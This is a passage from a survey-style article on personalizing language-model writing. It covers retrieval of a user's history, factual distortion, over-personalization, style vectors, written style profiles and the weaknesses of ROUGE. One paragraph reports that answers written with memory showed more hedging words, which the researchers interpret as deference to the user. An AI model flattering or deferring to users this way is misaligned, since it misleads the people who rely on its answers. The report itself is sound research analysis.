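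Copying can also give the wrong result. Another user, who had tagged four earlier films "dystopia" and two "sci-fi", chose "dystopia" for a film about a vampire plague in the near future. When BM25 or Contriever retrieved the past films, the model answered "sci-fi". According to Wang and colleagues, the retrievers found the user's science-fiction films and the model repeated their label. Their method, CURP, compresses the whole history into vectors instead of quoting it. One part summarises the user's general preferences and another depends on the request. The model gave the right answer with the general part alone, but answered "sci-fi" with the request-dependent part alone.

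The explanation is plausible but unproven. A prompt with eight past items, apparently not ranked by similarity, also led to "sci-fi", so the model may produce that label for this film whenever the prompt includes a few of the user's tags. Removing the science-fiction films from the prompt and asking again would show whether the explanation is right. General preferences aren't always the better guide either. The user tagged a story about teenagers surviving a third world war as "violence". The request-dependent part of CURP predicted this tag, while the general part predicted "action".

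Averages over the whole benchmark are more informative than six cases. Here are the results for prompts with different selections of past items:

| Past items in the prompt | Film tags, accuracy | Star ratings, average error | Headlines, ROUGE-1 | Tweets, ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.345 | 0.502 | 0.138 | 0.457 |
| Eight, unranked | 0.445 | 0.368 | 0.160 | 0.428 |
| BM25 | 0.431 | 0.314 | 0.168 | 0.446 |
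| Contriever | 0.448 | 0.284 | 0.177 | 0.447 |

History improved the first three tasks but lowered the score for tweets. Wang and colleagues blame long prompts and irrelevant material. Copying may also have lowered the score, though ROUGE alone can't confirm this. The tweet to be paraphrased already supplies the content, so words copied from other tweets can only displace it.

Patel and colleagues warn that longer generated texts can repeat whole sentences from a user's earlier documents and invent quantitative claims, though they don't report how often either happens.

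### When a user's history distorts facts

A model may also treat statements in past texts as evidence about the world. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, study cases in which a model answers a factual question correctly without a user's history but incorrectly with it. Their benchmark, PFQABench, deliberately uses questions that are close in topic to the history but can't be answered from it.

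The researchers took 500 users' past conversations from a test of long-term memory and embedded each conversation separately. For each one, they found the ten closest questions in a collection of factual questions that require combining several pieces of information. They ranked each user's candidates by how often they came up and how close their best match was, then sampled one question per user from the top 100. Another 500 questions, such as those about something the user said earlier, do require the history. The researchers used half of each set for training and half for testing.

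Three language models answered between 8.8% and 40.4% of the factual test questions correctly when the prompt included retrieved conversations. Accuracy on these questions fell further for all three as the researchers included more of the history.

The instructions probably cause part of the problem, because the prompt tells the model to answer "based on the relevant chat history" even when the history is useless for the question. This instruction can't by itself explain why accuracy falls as the history grows, but a longer prompt might reduce accuracy whatever it contains. The benchmark also lacks a comparison set of questions on unrelated topics, so it doesn't show that topic similarity makes the errors more likely.

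A second experiment has a more serious weakness. Small language models acted as students and learned facts from larger models acting as teachers. The students' final answers were on average 10.5% less accurate when the teacher had a personal history in its prompt. But the teachers without a history had instructions to explain in detail, step by step, as if to a beginner, while those with one had to answer concisely from the chat history. This difference could account for much of the gap.

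The proposed correction, FPPS, works inside the network. Let h be the list of numbers that a chosen layer computes without the history, h′ the list it computes with the history, and v = h′ − h the shift due to the history. A simple classifier reads h′ and estimates the probability p that the history is distorting the answer. In the version with the best overall results, the system then replaces h′ as follows:

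if p ≥ τ: h′ − v

if p < τ: h′ + γ(p − 0.5)s

Here τ is a threshold and γ sets the strength of the adjustment. The first line restores h, as if that layer had never received the history. The vector s points from the typical state for questions that need the history towards the typical state for factual questions. When p is below 0.5, the second line therefore pushes the model to rely more on the history.

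| Language model | Factual questions right, before and after (%) | Personal questions right, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 8.8 → 80.4 | 35.6 → 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 40.4 → 79.2 | 35.6 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 30.0 → 80.0 | 38.8 → 36.0 |

These gains are very large, and answers to personal questions get only slightly worse. However, the classifier's factual and personal training questions came from different collections, so it may have learned to tell the two kinds of question apart rather than to detect distortion. Turning the history off for factual questions is enough on this benchmark, but it wouldn't be for Nadia's letters, where a single sentence may need both a fact about the world and a detail from her past.

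Sun and colleagues measured this failure in answers to questions. It is reasonable to infer that a retrieved letter would introduce false statements into a new letter in the same way, but they didn't test this.

### Personal details where they don't belong

A detail from a user's history can be true but irrelevant to the answer. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) calls using such details over-personalization and tests for it with 1,700 questions about 20 users, based on long dialogues. In one example, the user's history is full of conversations about cooking, but the question asks for the difference between HTTP and HTTPS, two methods for transferring web pages. Other questions serve as bait because they resemble the user's interests on the surface but don't concern the user.

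A language model scored the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for leaving out unnecessary personal material. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, the score on unrelated questions was 99.9 without memory, 77.6 with ordinary retrieval and 38.0 with MemU, a more elaborate memory system. On the bait questions, the scores were 99.6, 59.0 and 37.4. A system without memory can't mention the user's life, so its near-perfect scores are expected, but the gap between the two memory systems shows that organising memories more elaborately can do more harm.

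Hu and colleagues traced the problem partly to retrieval. The memory systems returned memories even for unrelated questions, though mostly with low similarity to the question. A similarity threshold could filter out most of those, but it would let through the memories retrieved for bait questions, which were very similar to the question, at around 80% for MemU.

In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often memories from one area of life, such as health, inappropriately affected answers about another. This happened in 56.2% of cases on average when the prompt listed all the memories. Keeping only memories with a cosine similarity of at least 0.50 to the question reduced it to 24.4%, but the share of cases in which the model failed to use a helpful memory rose from 23.3% to 71.3%. Similarity to the question was therefore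 a poor test of whether a memory was useful.

Grouping the memories under headings such as health, family and finance worked better in one respect. Without removing anything from the prompt, it reduced inappropriate use by 8.8 percentage points on average and slightly reduced failures to use helpful memories, to 20.7%. This modest improvement came from telling the model which part of the user's life each memory belonged to. Labels such as "letters to companies" and "emails to friends" might help a writing assistant in the same way, though Hannoon and colleagues tested only facts and preferences.

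Most of this evidence concerns content, but memory can also change an answer's tone. When Hu and colleagues asked questions that invited the model to agree with the user, answers written with memory contained more words such as "really" and "might", which the researchers interpreted as signs of deference. A user's history can therefore change an answer's style in ways unrelated to how the user writes.

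### When a past text is just a good example

The last failure is misinterpreting results. Suppose a system writes better headlines after seeing one of a journalist's past headlines. The improvement may come from that journalist's habits, but any competent headline on a similar subject might have helped just as much. A developer who only compares results with and without the journalist's history will credit the whole improvement to personalization. *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026) criticizes surveys of the field for rarely separating real adaptation to users from side effects of the prompt.

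The simplest check for personalization is to replace the user's history with someone else's. *WASP* (2026) counts a success only when the right user's history produces results at least as good as those from another user's history and those from a model trained on the task without any personal history. It also compares the adapters (small sets of extra weights) that methods generate for different users. One earlier method's adapters had an average cosine similarity of 0.998, so it was making practically the same adjustment for everyone. The average for WASP's own method was 0.572.

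Replacing a user's whole history with a stranger's doesn't control for topic, because the stranger's history is usually about other things. The user's own history could therefore produce better results just by supplying relevant vocabulary. *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called ENOUGH, which replaces one record at a time with other users' records that have similar content.

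A record consists of a context, such as an article, and the user's response, such as a headline. Let S be the set of records in the prompt, and let ℓ(S) be the average log-probability per token that the language model gives to the text the user really wrote. A higher ℓ means that the records make the real text easier to predict. For each record r, the method finds K replacements from other users, matched on the task, the content of the context, relevance to the request, length and, where possible, date. It then compares two kinds of gain:

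own gain = ℓ(S) − ℓ(S without r)

replacement gain = ℓ(S with the replacement in r's place) − ℓ(S without r)

specificity of r = max(0, own gain) − (1/K) Σ max(0, replacement gain)

The sum runs over the K replacements. The subtraction leaves the part of the benefit that depends on whose record it is.

Suppose Omar, a journalist, needs a headline for an article about a flood. The prompt contains two of his past articles with their headlines, one on a flood and one on an election. These values of ℓ are invented:

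| Records in the prompt | ℓ |
|---|---|
| None | −2.50 |
| Omar's election record only | −2.40 |
| Omar's flood record only | −2.25 |
| Both of Omar's records | −2.20 |
| Omar's election record and a flood record by one of three others | −2.30, −2.25, −2.45 |
| Omar's flood record and an election record by one of three others | −2.15, −2.20, −2.25 |

Omar's flood record adds −2.20 − (−2.40) = 0.20. Its three replacements add 0.10, 0.15 and −0.05, and since the negative value counts as zero, their average is 0.083. The flood record's specificity is 0.20 − 0.083 = 0.117. His election record adds 0.05, but its replacements add 0.10, 0.05 and 0, which also averages 0.05. Its specificity is zero, so it helps only as much as anybody's election headline would. The set's specificity is the average of the two, 0.058. This score counts only because the two records together beat an empty prompt, by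 0.30. Without that condition, a harmful set could score well just because the replacements were even worse.

ENOUGH then values a set of records as

value = total gain + β × specificity − λ × length

after rescaling the gain and the specificity to make tasks comparable. The total gain stays in the sum, so specificity is a bonus and not a filter. A record that is merely a good example can still enter the prompt.

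The user's real text isn't available when the system writes a new one, so a small network learns to predict these quantities from training data. Given up to 20 records from Contriever, it adds them one at a time until no other record seems worth adding, and it may use none.

### How much of the gain is personal

Liu and colleagues tested the finished system on six LaMP tasks by changing the selected records and measuring the gain in log-probability per token over an empty prompt:

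| Records in the prompt | Gain |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 0.041 |
| With matched replacements from other users | 0.024 |
| With the pairing of contexts and responses shuffled | 0.018 |
| With random replacements from other users | 0.012 |
| Another user's whole set | 0.005 |

Matched replacements kept 0.024 of the 0.041, or nearly three fifths. Generic help explains at most that much, because any of the user's own records left in the prompt would account for some of the 0.024. The personal part could also be larger because the test excluded the 12.5% of records that lacked three close matches, and these may include the most distinctive ones. The researchers call the result a replacement effect for one language model and don't claim that a user's identity causes it.

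Even what is specific to a user isn't necessarily style. Two journalists may write articles about floods with very similar content, while only one of them always blames the government in the headline. That habit is personal, but it is mostly an opinion. Tweets, which come closest to everyday personal writing, pose a different problem. The public dataset contains only the user's tweets, without any context, and the matching procedure isn't allowed to use the response itself, so it has no content to match.

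ENOUGH did better than eight other ways of choosing or using records on all six tasks, though its lead on generated text was small. For headlines, it scored 19.9 on ROUGE-1, compared with 19.4 for the best alternative. Three annotators also compared the two methods' headlines blind for consistency with the user's style. They preferred ENOUGH's in 61.3% of judgements and the alternative's in 17.7%, and the rest were ties. The figures for tweets were almost the same. These judgements are better evidence about style than ROUGE, but they don't isolate the effect of the specificity bonus, because ENOUGH also chooses how many records to use.

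The researchers ran ablations, removing one component at a time to isolate its effect. Without the bonus, quality fell significantly and the selected histories became slightly shorter. Forcing a fixed number of records also lowered quality and made harmful results more common. Dropping the length penalty raised a combined quality index only from 99.9 to 100.2, while the average history in the prompt grew from 512 to 741 tokens.

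Other tests show why a system needs to be able to stop adding records. With the five records that Contriever ranked highest, 23.2% of outputs were worse than with no history, and with ten records 31.7% were. In a controlled test of ENOUGH, adding an irrelevant record to the candidates raised the share of harmful results from 11.9% to 13.1%. Adding a record that was on topic but conflicted with the user's behaviour raised it to 19.0%. This is the most direct evidence here against using topic as a stand-in for style, since the system had more trouble rejecting a misleading record on the right topic than an irrelevant one.

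### Why a topical match still helps

Topic still matters for retrieval. In the same experiment, matched records from other users helped twice as much as random ones (0.024 versus 0.012). Omar also needs the vocabulary of flood reporting and a sense of what such headlines usually include, and somebody else's flood headline can show him these even though it can't show his own habits. This probably explains part of the consistent advantage of relevant over random samples in LongLaMP, described earlier.

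Relevance can also help a system learn about the user. In Wang and colleagues' results for star ratings, eight unranked reviews reduced the average error from 0.502 to 0.368, and the reviews closest in meaning reduced it to 0.284. This is probably because a similar past review shows how many stars this person gives for a particular kind of praise or complaint.

Some habits of style appear only when a person writes about certain topics. One reviewer in Patel and colleagues' study judges songs by comparing them with earlier versions. The model found this habit in the reviewer's relevant past reviews, and the reviewer made such comparisons again in the new one. By contrast, the reviewer's sign-off appeared word for word in the samples and the new review, and a system might have learned it from reviews of almost anything.

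The difficulty is using one score to find both kinds of evidence. For Nadia's note, the complaint to the shop is the best source for the bicycle's name and what was wrong with its brakes, while the email about camping is the best source for how she talks to friends. Ranking by topic doesn't indicate that the model should take only the facts from the complaint, not its tone.

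## Giving the model a person's style apart from past content

Several newer methods extract the style from Nadia's past writing and give it to the language model in another form, such as a vector, a written profile or an instruction, instead of relying on whole texts like her complaint. Each method needs a way to separate her style from what she was writing about.

### Subtracting a neutral version

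StyleVector, the method that Zhang and colleagues used to rank headlines by style, works on activations, the lists of numbers that a language model's layers compute for each token. It has four steps:

1. A general language model receives the request behind each past text, such as the article that needed a headline, and writes its own response. This is the neutral version.
2. The model that will write for the user reads the request followed by the user's real text, and then the request followed by the neutral version. Each time, the system records one layer's activation at the last token.
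3. The system subtracts the neutral activation from the real one and averages the differences over the user's history.
4. While the model writes something new, the system adds a multiple of this average to the same layer at every new token.

In symbols:

s = (1/n) Σ [h(xᵢ, yᵢ) − h(xᵢ, ŷᵢ)]

h′ = h + αs

Here xᵢ is a past request, yᵢ the user's text, ŷᵢ the neutral version and h the activation. The vector s represents the user's style, and α sets how strongly s affects the output.

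Suppose an activation has only two numbers, one for informality and one for talk about food. (Real activations have thousands of numbers without such labels.) Nadia's history consists of two emails to friends:

| Past email | Real text | Neutral version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camping weekend | (5, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Film | (3, 0) | (2, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Average | | | (2, 0) |

She mentioned food more than the neutral version did in one email and less in the other, so the two differences in content cancel. If the activation for her bicycle note is (1, 1) and α is 0.5, steering changes it to (2, 1), which makes the note chattier without adding anything about food.

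Now suppose she brings up food in every email, though nothing in the requests calls for it. Averaging removes content that varies from text to text, but the food remains because it recurs. The differences might be (3, 2) and (1, 2), which average to (2, 2). Steering then produces (2, 2), and the note about the bicycle shifts towards the topic of food.

Zhang and colleagues report a relative improvement of 8%, which is about the average gain over the same model without personalization across two metrics and six tasks from LaMP and LongLaMP. Gains in ROUGE-L ranged from 0.2% for abstracts to 25.8% for scholarly titles.

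The largest gain, 25.8% for titles, fell to 1.5% when *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested StyleVector with a newer model, Llama-3-8B. The gain for headlines was 16%. Without personalization, the original model had scored 0.109 on titles, while the newer one scored 0.388. The original model may have surrounded its titles with other text, in which case much of the 25.8% gain could have come from learning to write only the title.

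The storage savings are easier to establish. A style vector takes about 0.01 megabytes per user, compared with 17 for the adapter that per-user fine-tuning produces, which is the 1,700-fold reduction the paper highlights. Keeping a user's history for retrieval took between 0.10 and 0.83 megabytes, so the reduction relative to retrieval is roughly 10-fold to 80-fold.

### How content gets into the vector

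The neutral version answers the same request as the user's text but isn't a paraphrase of that text, so how closely the two match in content depends on how much the request specifies. In the tweet task, the request contains a paraphrase of the tweet, so the general model has little to invent. In the Reddit task, the request contains a summary averaging 28 tokens, while the user's post averages 263. The general model therefore has to make up most of its post, and the subtraction compares two texts that may say quite different things.

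The neutral version also has a style, that of the language model that wrote it. Subtracting it leaves whatever distinguishes Nadia's writing from the model's, including features she shares with most people. Zhang and colleagues found that a simple classifier could tell users' real texts from the neutral versions at every layer, with an AUC above 0.85, but it could have done so by recognising human writing in general.

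Changing a user's history gives better evidence that the vector contains personal style. The researchers had a language model rewrite one user's past headlines to end in exclamation marks, then recomputed the vector. The new headline about keeping teenagers safe online also ended in an exclamation mark. When they instead removed the colons from the past headlines, the new headline lost its colon too. This is only one user, but the rewriting was meant to change the headlines' form, not their subjects, so the vector must have carried some of that form.

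Chen and colleagues call the unwanted content "semantic residue" and try to reduce it with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes an activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set and rebuilds the activation from them. Ideally, each feature has one recognisable meaning, so style and subject matter have separate features. Their method, GLASS, averages the features over all the tokens in a user's past texts and rebuilds a vector from the average. When the researchers mismatched the topics or lengths of the texts used to build the vectors, headline quality fell less with GLASS than with conventional methods.

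GLASS has no step that discards the features for subject matter. Rebuilding is a linear operation, so averaging the features and then rebuilding gives the same vector as rebuilding each activation and then averaging. The result approximates the user's average activation, which includes whatever the user habitually writes about. Using this approximation instead of the average of the raw activations raised ROUGE-L for titles from 0.383 to 0.406, but the gain doesn't show that the approximation removed content.

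GLASS adds a second vector for the kind of request. It groups past requests by vocabulary and computes a separate vector for each group, which could help someone who writes formally in one setting and casually in another. But it also groups new requests by vocabulary, so Nadia's note about the bicycle could still be grouped with the complaint.

Another way to clean the vector is to be selective about which words contribute to it. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SteerX*, score every token t in a past text by how much the user's other texts help a language model predict it:

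Δ(t) = log p(t | request, other texts) − log p(t | request)

If Nadia's other emails raise the probability of "cheers" from 1% to 4%, then Δ is ln 4 = 1.39. That is above the threshold of 1.0 that the researchers used for reviews, so SteerX keeps the word. If they raise the probability of "but" from 10% to 12%, Δ is 0.18 and SteerX drops it. A language model then turns the remaining words into a fluent description, and the description's activation contributes to the style vector.

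This score identifies what is predictable about a person, which is not always style. If Nadia often writes about cycling, her other emails will also raise the probability of "bicycle". Zhao and colleagues regard common connecting words as boilerplate that seldom reflects a user's preferences, although methods such as Delta identify writers by these words. The benefit over StyleVector was small. On reviews, the METEOR score rose from 0.210 to 0.214 with one language model and fell from 0.220 to 0.219 with a larger one.

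### Several directions of style

Using a single vector also treats a person's style as one thing. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (Tran, Bao and Carpuat, 2026) builds a separate direction for each of several aspects, such as tone, syntax and figurative language. For tone, a language model rewrites a sample of the person's writing four times, keeping the content but reversing the tone. The direction for tone is the average difference when the activations for these rewrites are subtracted from those for the original style.

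This comparison controls content better than StyleVector's, since each rewrite is supposed to say the same thing as the sample. Changing only one aspect at a time is difficult, though. For each aspect, GPT-4.1 rated how much 200 rewrites had changed in six respects. The table shows how often the intended aspect had changed most.

| Intended change | Changed most (%) |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 98.5 |
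| Tone | 93.5 |
| Syntax | 87.0 |
| Perspective | 63.5 |
| Figurative language | 50.5 |
| Structure | 25.5 |

Replacing a word can leave the rest of a text unchanged, but reorganising an argument almost always changes its sentences too. The final system's four directions are figurative language, tone, perspective and structure, and three of these come from the least clean rewrites.

The directions shared a large component. After it was removed, 60% of the pairs of remainders pointed in partly opposite directions. Some opposition is expected because deviations from a shared average have to balance out, but the remainders did affect the output. Tran and colleagues measured closeness to the target style with the same-conversation embedding. Steering with the shared component alone scored 0.267, adding the remainders raised the score to 0.339, and reversing them lowered it to 0.153. The remainders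 alone scored −0.166, so they are useful only as corrections to the shared component.

Tran and colleagues call the common part an authorship backbone, but acknowledge that it may partly reflect the model that wrote the rewrites. Each direction is computed by subtracting that model's prose from the target style, so traits of that prose could appear in all of them, as they could in StyleVector.

The system combines four directions, giving more weight to large numbers and to directions that agree with the others. On development data this scored 0.485, compared with 0.463 for figurative language, the best single direction, and 0.442 for a plain average of all four.

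The final test was to rewrite an existing text in another person's style. With the language model Qwen3-4B, similarity to the target style was only slightly higher than with a single StyleVector direction, at 0.678 against 0.655 for Reddit posts. With a Llama model, similarity rose much more for tweets, from 0.567 to 0.763, but partly at the expense of content, as the score for preserving meaning fell from 0.704 to 0.551.

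Steering has more trouble with a list of separate preferences. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) made vectors for 36 preferences, including bullet points, rhyme and sarcasm. Preferences that affect a whole text, such as a formal tone, worked best in both language models they tested. Rhyme, which matters mainly at the ends of lines, was among the worst. Many vectors also had less effect on summaries and emails than on the short questions used to create them.

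Combining two vectors lowered the average expression of the preferences by 16 to 40 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the language model and the method of combining. With four vectors, most methods left the preferences unexpressed or worse. The directions Tran and colleagues combine may interfere less because they all come from one sample and largely agree. A request for short sentences, no emoji and a formal greeting is closer to the case where the vectors interfere more.

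### A written profile alongside the samples

SP-Refine, the method of Patel and colleagues, puts the style into words. It starts from the four past texts most relevant to the request and makes four calls to a language model:

1. The model fills in a form with 28 aspects of style, including hedging, passive voice, opening moves and paragraph length. For each aspect it describes a pattern and quotes evidence, and for most it also lists things to avoid. It has to write "not observable from samples" where the texts show nothing.
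2. Using the samples but not the profile, the model writes a draft.
3. It revises the draft to fit the profile and the samples, and scores the result from 1 to 5 on vocabulary, syntax, tone, structure and formatting.
4. It revises again, starting with the lowest scores.

On the LongLaMP tasks and language models described earlier, SP-Refine beat the standard retrieval prompt in 25 of 27 comparisons of word overlap, by 10.2% on average. It also did better in eight of nine settings when a language model judged style.

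Most of this gain doesn't depend on the profile. In step 2, the model is prompted to silently identify the author's habits, write the draft, and check it against the samples. The table shows the results of four versions, each averaged over the nine combinations of task and language model.

| Version | ROUGE-L | Judged style (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard retrieval prompt | 0.174 | 2.46 |
| Step 2 only: samples, no written profile | 0.189 | 2.64 |
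| Profile only, without the samples | 0.171 | 2.66 |
| Complete SP-Refine | 0.191 | 2.67 |

Most of the improvement came from a clearer instruction about what to take from the samples. The profile and the two revisions added little on average, though they helped in some cases. With DeepSeek's reviews, for example, they raised the style score from 2.47 to 2.69, almost entirely through better formatting.

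Writing from the profile alone scored lower on word overlap than the complete method in all 27 comparisons. Patel and colleagues conclude that a profile can guide revision but can't replace the samples. That holds for word overlap, but the judged style was almost the same with and without the samples. Compared with the step 2 drafts, the profile-only texts scored lower on vocabulary in all nine settings and higher on formatting in six. Part of the samples' advantage in word overlap probably comes from their content.

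The profile also contains some content. One of its 28 aspects is the writer's technical vocabulary, and for a researcher who studies computer networks, the model listed "NetFlow v5" and "HTTP tunnels". These terms are useful for the researcher's next paper on network traffic, but not for a grant application on another subject.

Some profile entries predicted the user's real text well. The network researcher's profile gave an average sentence length of 24 words, and the real abstract averaged 25.5. The real abstract also contained the phrase "is carried out using", which the profile had quoted from an earlier abstract.

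But people don't always follow their own profiles. Besides the researcher's "we propose" and the reviewer's missing star rating, mentioned earlier, a Reddit user gave suggestions in running text where the profile predicted a numbered list. Revising towards the profile then makes the text less like what the person would have written. This may be one reason the revisions lowered DeepSeek's word overlap in eight of nine comparisons, though by no more than 0.010.

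### Turning an embedding into a prompt

A profile written by a language model contains only the features that model detects. *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts* (Kim and Jurgens, 2026) instead obtains the description from a style embedding. Kim and Jurgens wanted descriptions that work as instructions, so they started with instructions and generated texts from them.

GPT-4o proposed style features in 26 categories, such as "Use all caps for emphasis" and "Use premise-conclusion structure", and the researchers removed near-duplicates by hand, leaving 1,010. Three language models then answered 300,000 real questions from sites such as Reddit, using prompts that each combined one to ten features. This produced 1.8 million answers whose exact style instructions were known.

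A style embedding turns each answer into a vector. A small network converts the vector into 20 artificial tokens, and a language model generates a style prompt from them. Training adjusts only the small network, so that this prompt matches the original. One generated prompt was "The author uses poetic descriptive style, uses anaphora in sentence beginnings" (anaphora is starting successive sentences with the same words).

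Every prompt in the training data was a list of style features, so the system has almost no way to mention content such as a bicycle. Kim and Jurgens found no such leaks in the outputs they inspected. However, content can still influence which style features appear. If the embedding places legal questions near professional language, an informal writer who discusses tenancy law might get a prompt asking for formality.

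A language model read the texts and wrote descriptions, which matched the original prompts less well than prompts drawn at random from the dataset did. The random prompts had an advantage in wording because they came from the same list of features as the originals. But they also scored higher when a language model rated how similar the prompts were, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

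The prompts also worked for texts by people, for which no correct prompt exists. A language model's new answers were 26% closer in style to the human text when it followed the prompts than when it imitated the text directly. The new answers were to different questions, so copying the text's subject matter couldn't help. Kim and Jurgens measured closeness with the embedding that their system had decoded, but two other embeddings showed the same trend.

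### Why descriptions lose information

A description of someone's style is a summary, and many different texts can fit it. Suppose the drama critic alternates 4-word sentences with 30-word ones. Any of the critic's reviews would show this pattern, but a profile might accurately record only the average of 17 words, which a model could match by writing only 17-word sentences. The profile-only version of SP-Refine even tells the model to keep sentence length within 20% of the profile's figure.

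Descriptions also tend to omit how often a writer does something and under what conditions. "Uses dashes for emphasis" could describe someone who does so once a page, in every other sentence, or only when making a joke. A longer profile could include these details, but somebody would have to notice them first, and four short texts may not provide enough examples to establish the rule.

Exact wording is the most obvious loss. SP-Refine quotes phrases as evidence, which explains how its profile could preserve a reviewer's sign-off. Kim and Jurgens's list has no entry for one person's sign-off. Its entries keep content out by being general, but entries general enough to exclude the bicycle will also exclude most of what only Nadia would write.

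A sample's extra information helps only if the model uses it well. The decoded prompts did better than direct imitation, even though the imitating model had the whole text. In Tran and colleagues' experiments, a model simply asked to imitate a sample copied much of its wording. For Reddit posts rewritten by the Llama model, the average ROUGE-L overlap with the sample was 0.591 with this request, compared with 0.039 with steering. A description directs the model to specific habits that it would otherwise have to infer from the sample.

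### When personal habits conflict with an instruction

All the methods so far assume that the user wants their usual style. But users also give instructions, and *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that these can erase the personal part of the output. Its method, PsPLUG, treats personalization as a residual, meaning what remains different about the user's text after the instruction takes effect.

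A language model summarises the user's history, and an embedding model turns the summary into a vector. A small network trained on many users converts this vector into an artificial token. The system places this token before the request, along with one token for the request and one shared by all users, and leaves the language model unchanged.

For each training request, the researchers add a style instruction and let the unpersonalized model respond. PsPLUG then learns to favour the user's real text over this response. Let r(y) measure how much the artificial tokens raise the probability of a text y:

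r(y) = log p(y | request, instruction, user) − log p(y | request, instruction)

loss = −log σ(β[r(user's text) − r(styled response)])

σ is the function used in the Bradley-Terry model, and β controls how sharply the loss responds to the difference. When the system writes, a separate number α scales the user's token, so a developer can strengthen or weaken the personalization.

The researchers tested four instructions. The table compares ROUGE-1 scores on scholarly titles for PsPLUG, retrieval, and PPlug, an earlier method that also adds learned inputs.

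| Instruction | No personalization | Retrieval | PPlug | PsPLUG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.426 | 0.459 | 0.462 | 0.463 |
| Warm and humorous | 0.248 | 0.259 | 0.470 | 0.476 |
| Sharply critical | 0.304 | 0.312 | 0.422 | 0.441 |
| Concise and formal | 0.441 | 0.464 | 0.471 | 0.465 |
| Reflective and elaborate | 0.206 | 0.217 | 0.322 | 0.346 |

The scores compare each output with a title that the user wrote without a style instruction, so a model that follows an instruction to write a humorous title will score badly. This would explain why the unpersonalized model's score dropped just as far as retrieval's. Song and colleagues interpret the drops as a collapse of personalization, but that can't explain the unpersonalized model's drop. PsPLUG's score rose slightly with the instruction to be warm and humorous, which suggests that its titles were not very humorous.

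The training could encourage the network to disregard the instruction. In each pair, the preferred text is the user's own, written without the instruction, and the rejected text follows it, so learning to ignore the instruction can lower the loss. This doesn't seem to have happened on tweets, where PsPLUG received the highest scores for following the requested style, and human raters broadly agreed with the language model that judged it. Tweets may leave more room for a change of tone than titles do.

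ROUGE also can't determine what Nadia wants when her instructions conflict with her habits. If she asks for a formal note, her request is better evidence of what she wants than her habit of chatting. The residual should then affect only choices the instruction leaves open, such as her usual greeting or the order of her points. Changing α can't limit the residual to those choices, because it strengthens or weakens all her habits together.

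### What a person can read and correct

The main methods differ in how they try to keep content out, and in what they let the user see:

| Method | Protection against content | What it needs from the user | What the user can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleVector | Subtracts a neutral answer to the same request | Past texts with their requests | Words closest to the vector |
| Separate directions for aspects of style | Subtracts rewrites with the same content | A sample of writing | Names of the aspects |
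| SP-Refine | Instructions to extract style and leave facts unchanged | Four relevant past texts | A full profile with quotations |
| PsPLUG | Prefers the real text to a styled answer to the same request | A history that a model can summarise | The summary, but not the learned token |
| Style-eliciting prompts | Limits the output to descriptions of style | A text to embed | The complete prompt |

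Steering and learned tokens require access to the language model's internals, so a user of a commercial chatbot can't apply them. SP-Refine and the decoded prompts produce ordinary text, which works with any model that follows instructions.

Text is also easier to correct than a vector. Zhang and colleagues could list the word pieces in one user's headlines that lay closest to the style vector, including the colon, "ips" (from "Tips") and "for". The list is a helpful check, but the user can't delete "for" from the vector. The critic could delete "vivid adjectives" from a written profile before asking for a letter to her bank. With SP-Refine this might not be enough, because the model still receives her reviews as input and could pick up the adjectives from them. If she deleted the line from a decoded prompt, the habit could come only from the model's own defaults.

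None of these methods reliably produces the right register. StyleVector uses the same average for every request, and SP-Refine builds its profile from texts chosen by topic, so its profile for the bicycle note would describe how Nadia writes to companies. With readable profiles, Nadia could at least keep one for companies and one for friends, and choose between them herself.

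## Checking whether the output sounds like the person

Most gains reported so far are in word-overlap scores such as ROUGE and METEOR, which can rise without the output sounding any more like the user. Researchers have therefore also tried authorship programs, language models as judges, and the writers' own opinions.

### Why word overlap mostly measures content

Suppose an assistant has to write the commuter's message to the flatmate, and the real message was "train's late again, start without me". ROUGE-1 is usually twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two texts. Most ROUGE programs first convert text to lowercase and remove punctuation, so the real message counts as seven words, with "train's" split into "train" and "s".

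| Output | Words | Shared words | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The train is late again. Please start without me." | 9 | 6 | 12 / 16 = 0.75 |
| "train's delayed again, go ahead without me" | 8 | 5 | 10 / 15 = 0.67 |

The stiff message scores higher because it happens to contain "late" and "start". The other one has the commuter's contraction, lower-case opening and clipped phrasing, but these add only a single matching "s". Overlap depends partly on style, but the commuter could have written the message in several equally typical ways, and the score measures overlap only with the one the commuter chose.

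*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) uses ROUGE and METEOR only to check that a model has kept to the content it was given. Showing GPT-4o five samples of a person's writing changed its output in a way that ROUGE hardly registered. ROUGE-L rose from 0.21 to 0.24, averaged over four kinds of writing. For emails, though, an attribution program placed the right person among its first five guesses 60% of the time with the samples, up from 29% without them.

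In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested the measures themselves on 636 items from eight kinds of writing. In one task, a measure had to pick which of two texts was by the author of a sample. In another, a language model wrote both texts in response to the same request, and the measure had to pick the one written when the model was given a sample of the person's style. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

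| Measure | Right author (%) | Personalized text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (overlap of short word sequences) | 70.0 | 63.1 |
| ROUGE-1 | 69.5 | 61.3 |
| METEOR | 65.4 | 54.7 |
| Same-conversation embedding | 67.0 | 55.8 |
| StyleDistance | 66.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 80.7 | 67.8 |

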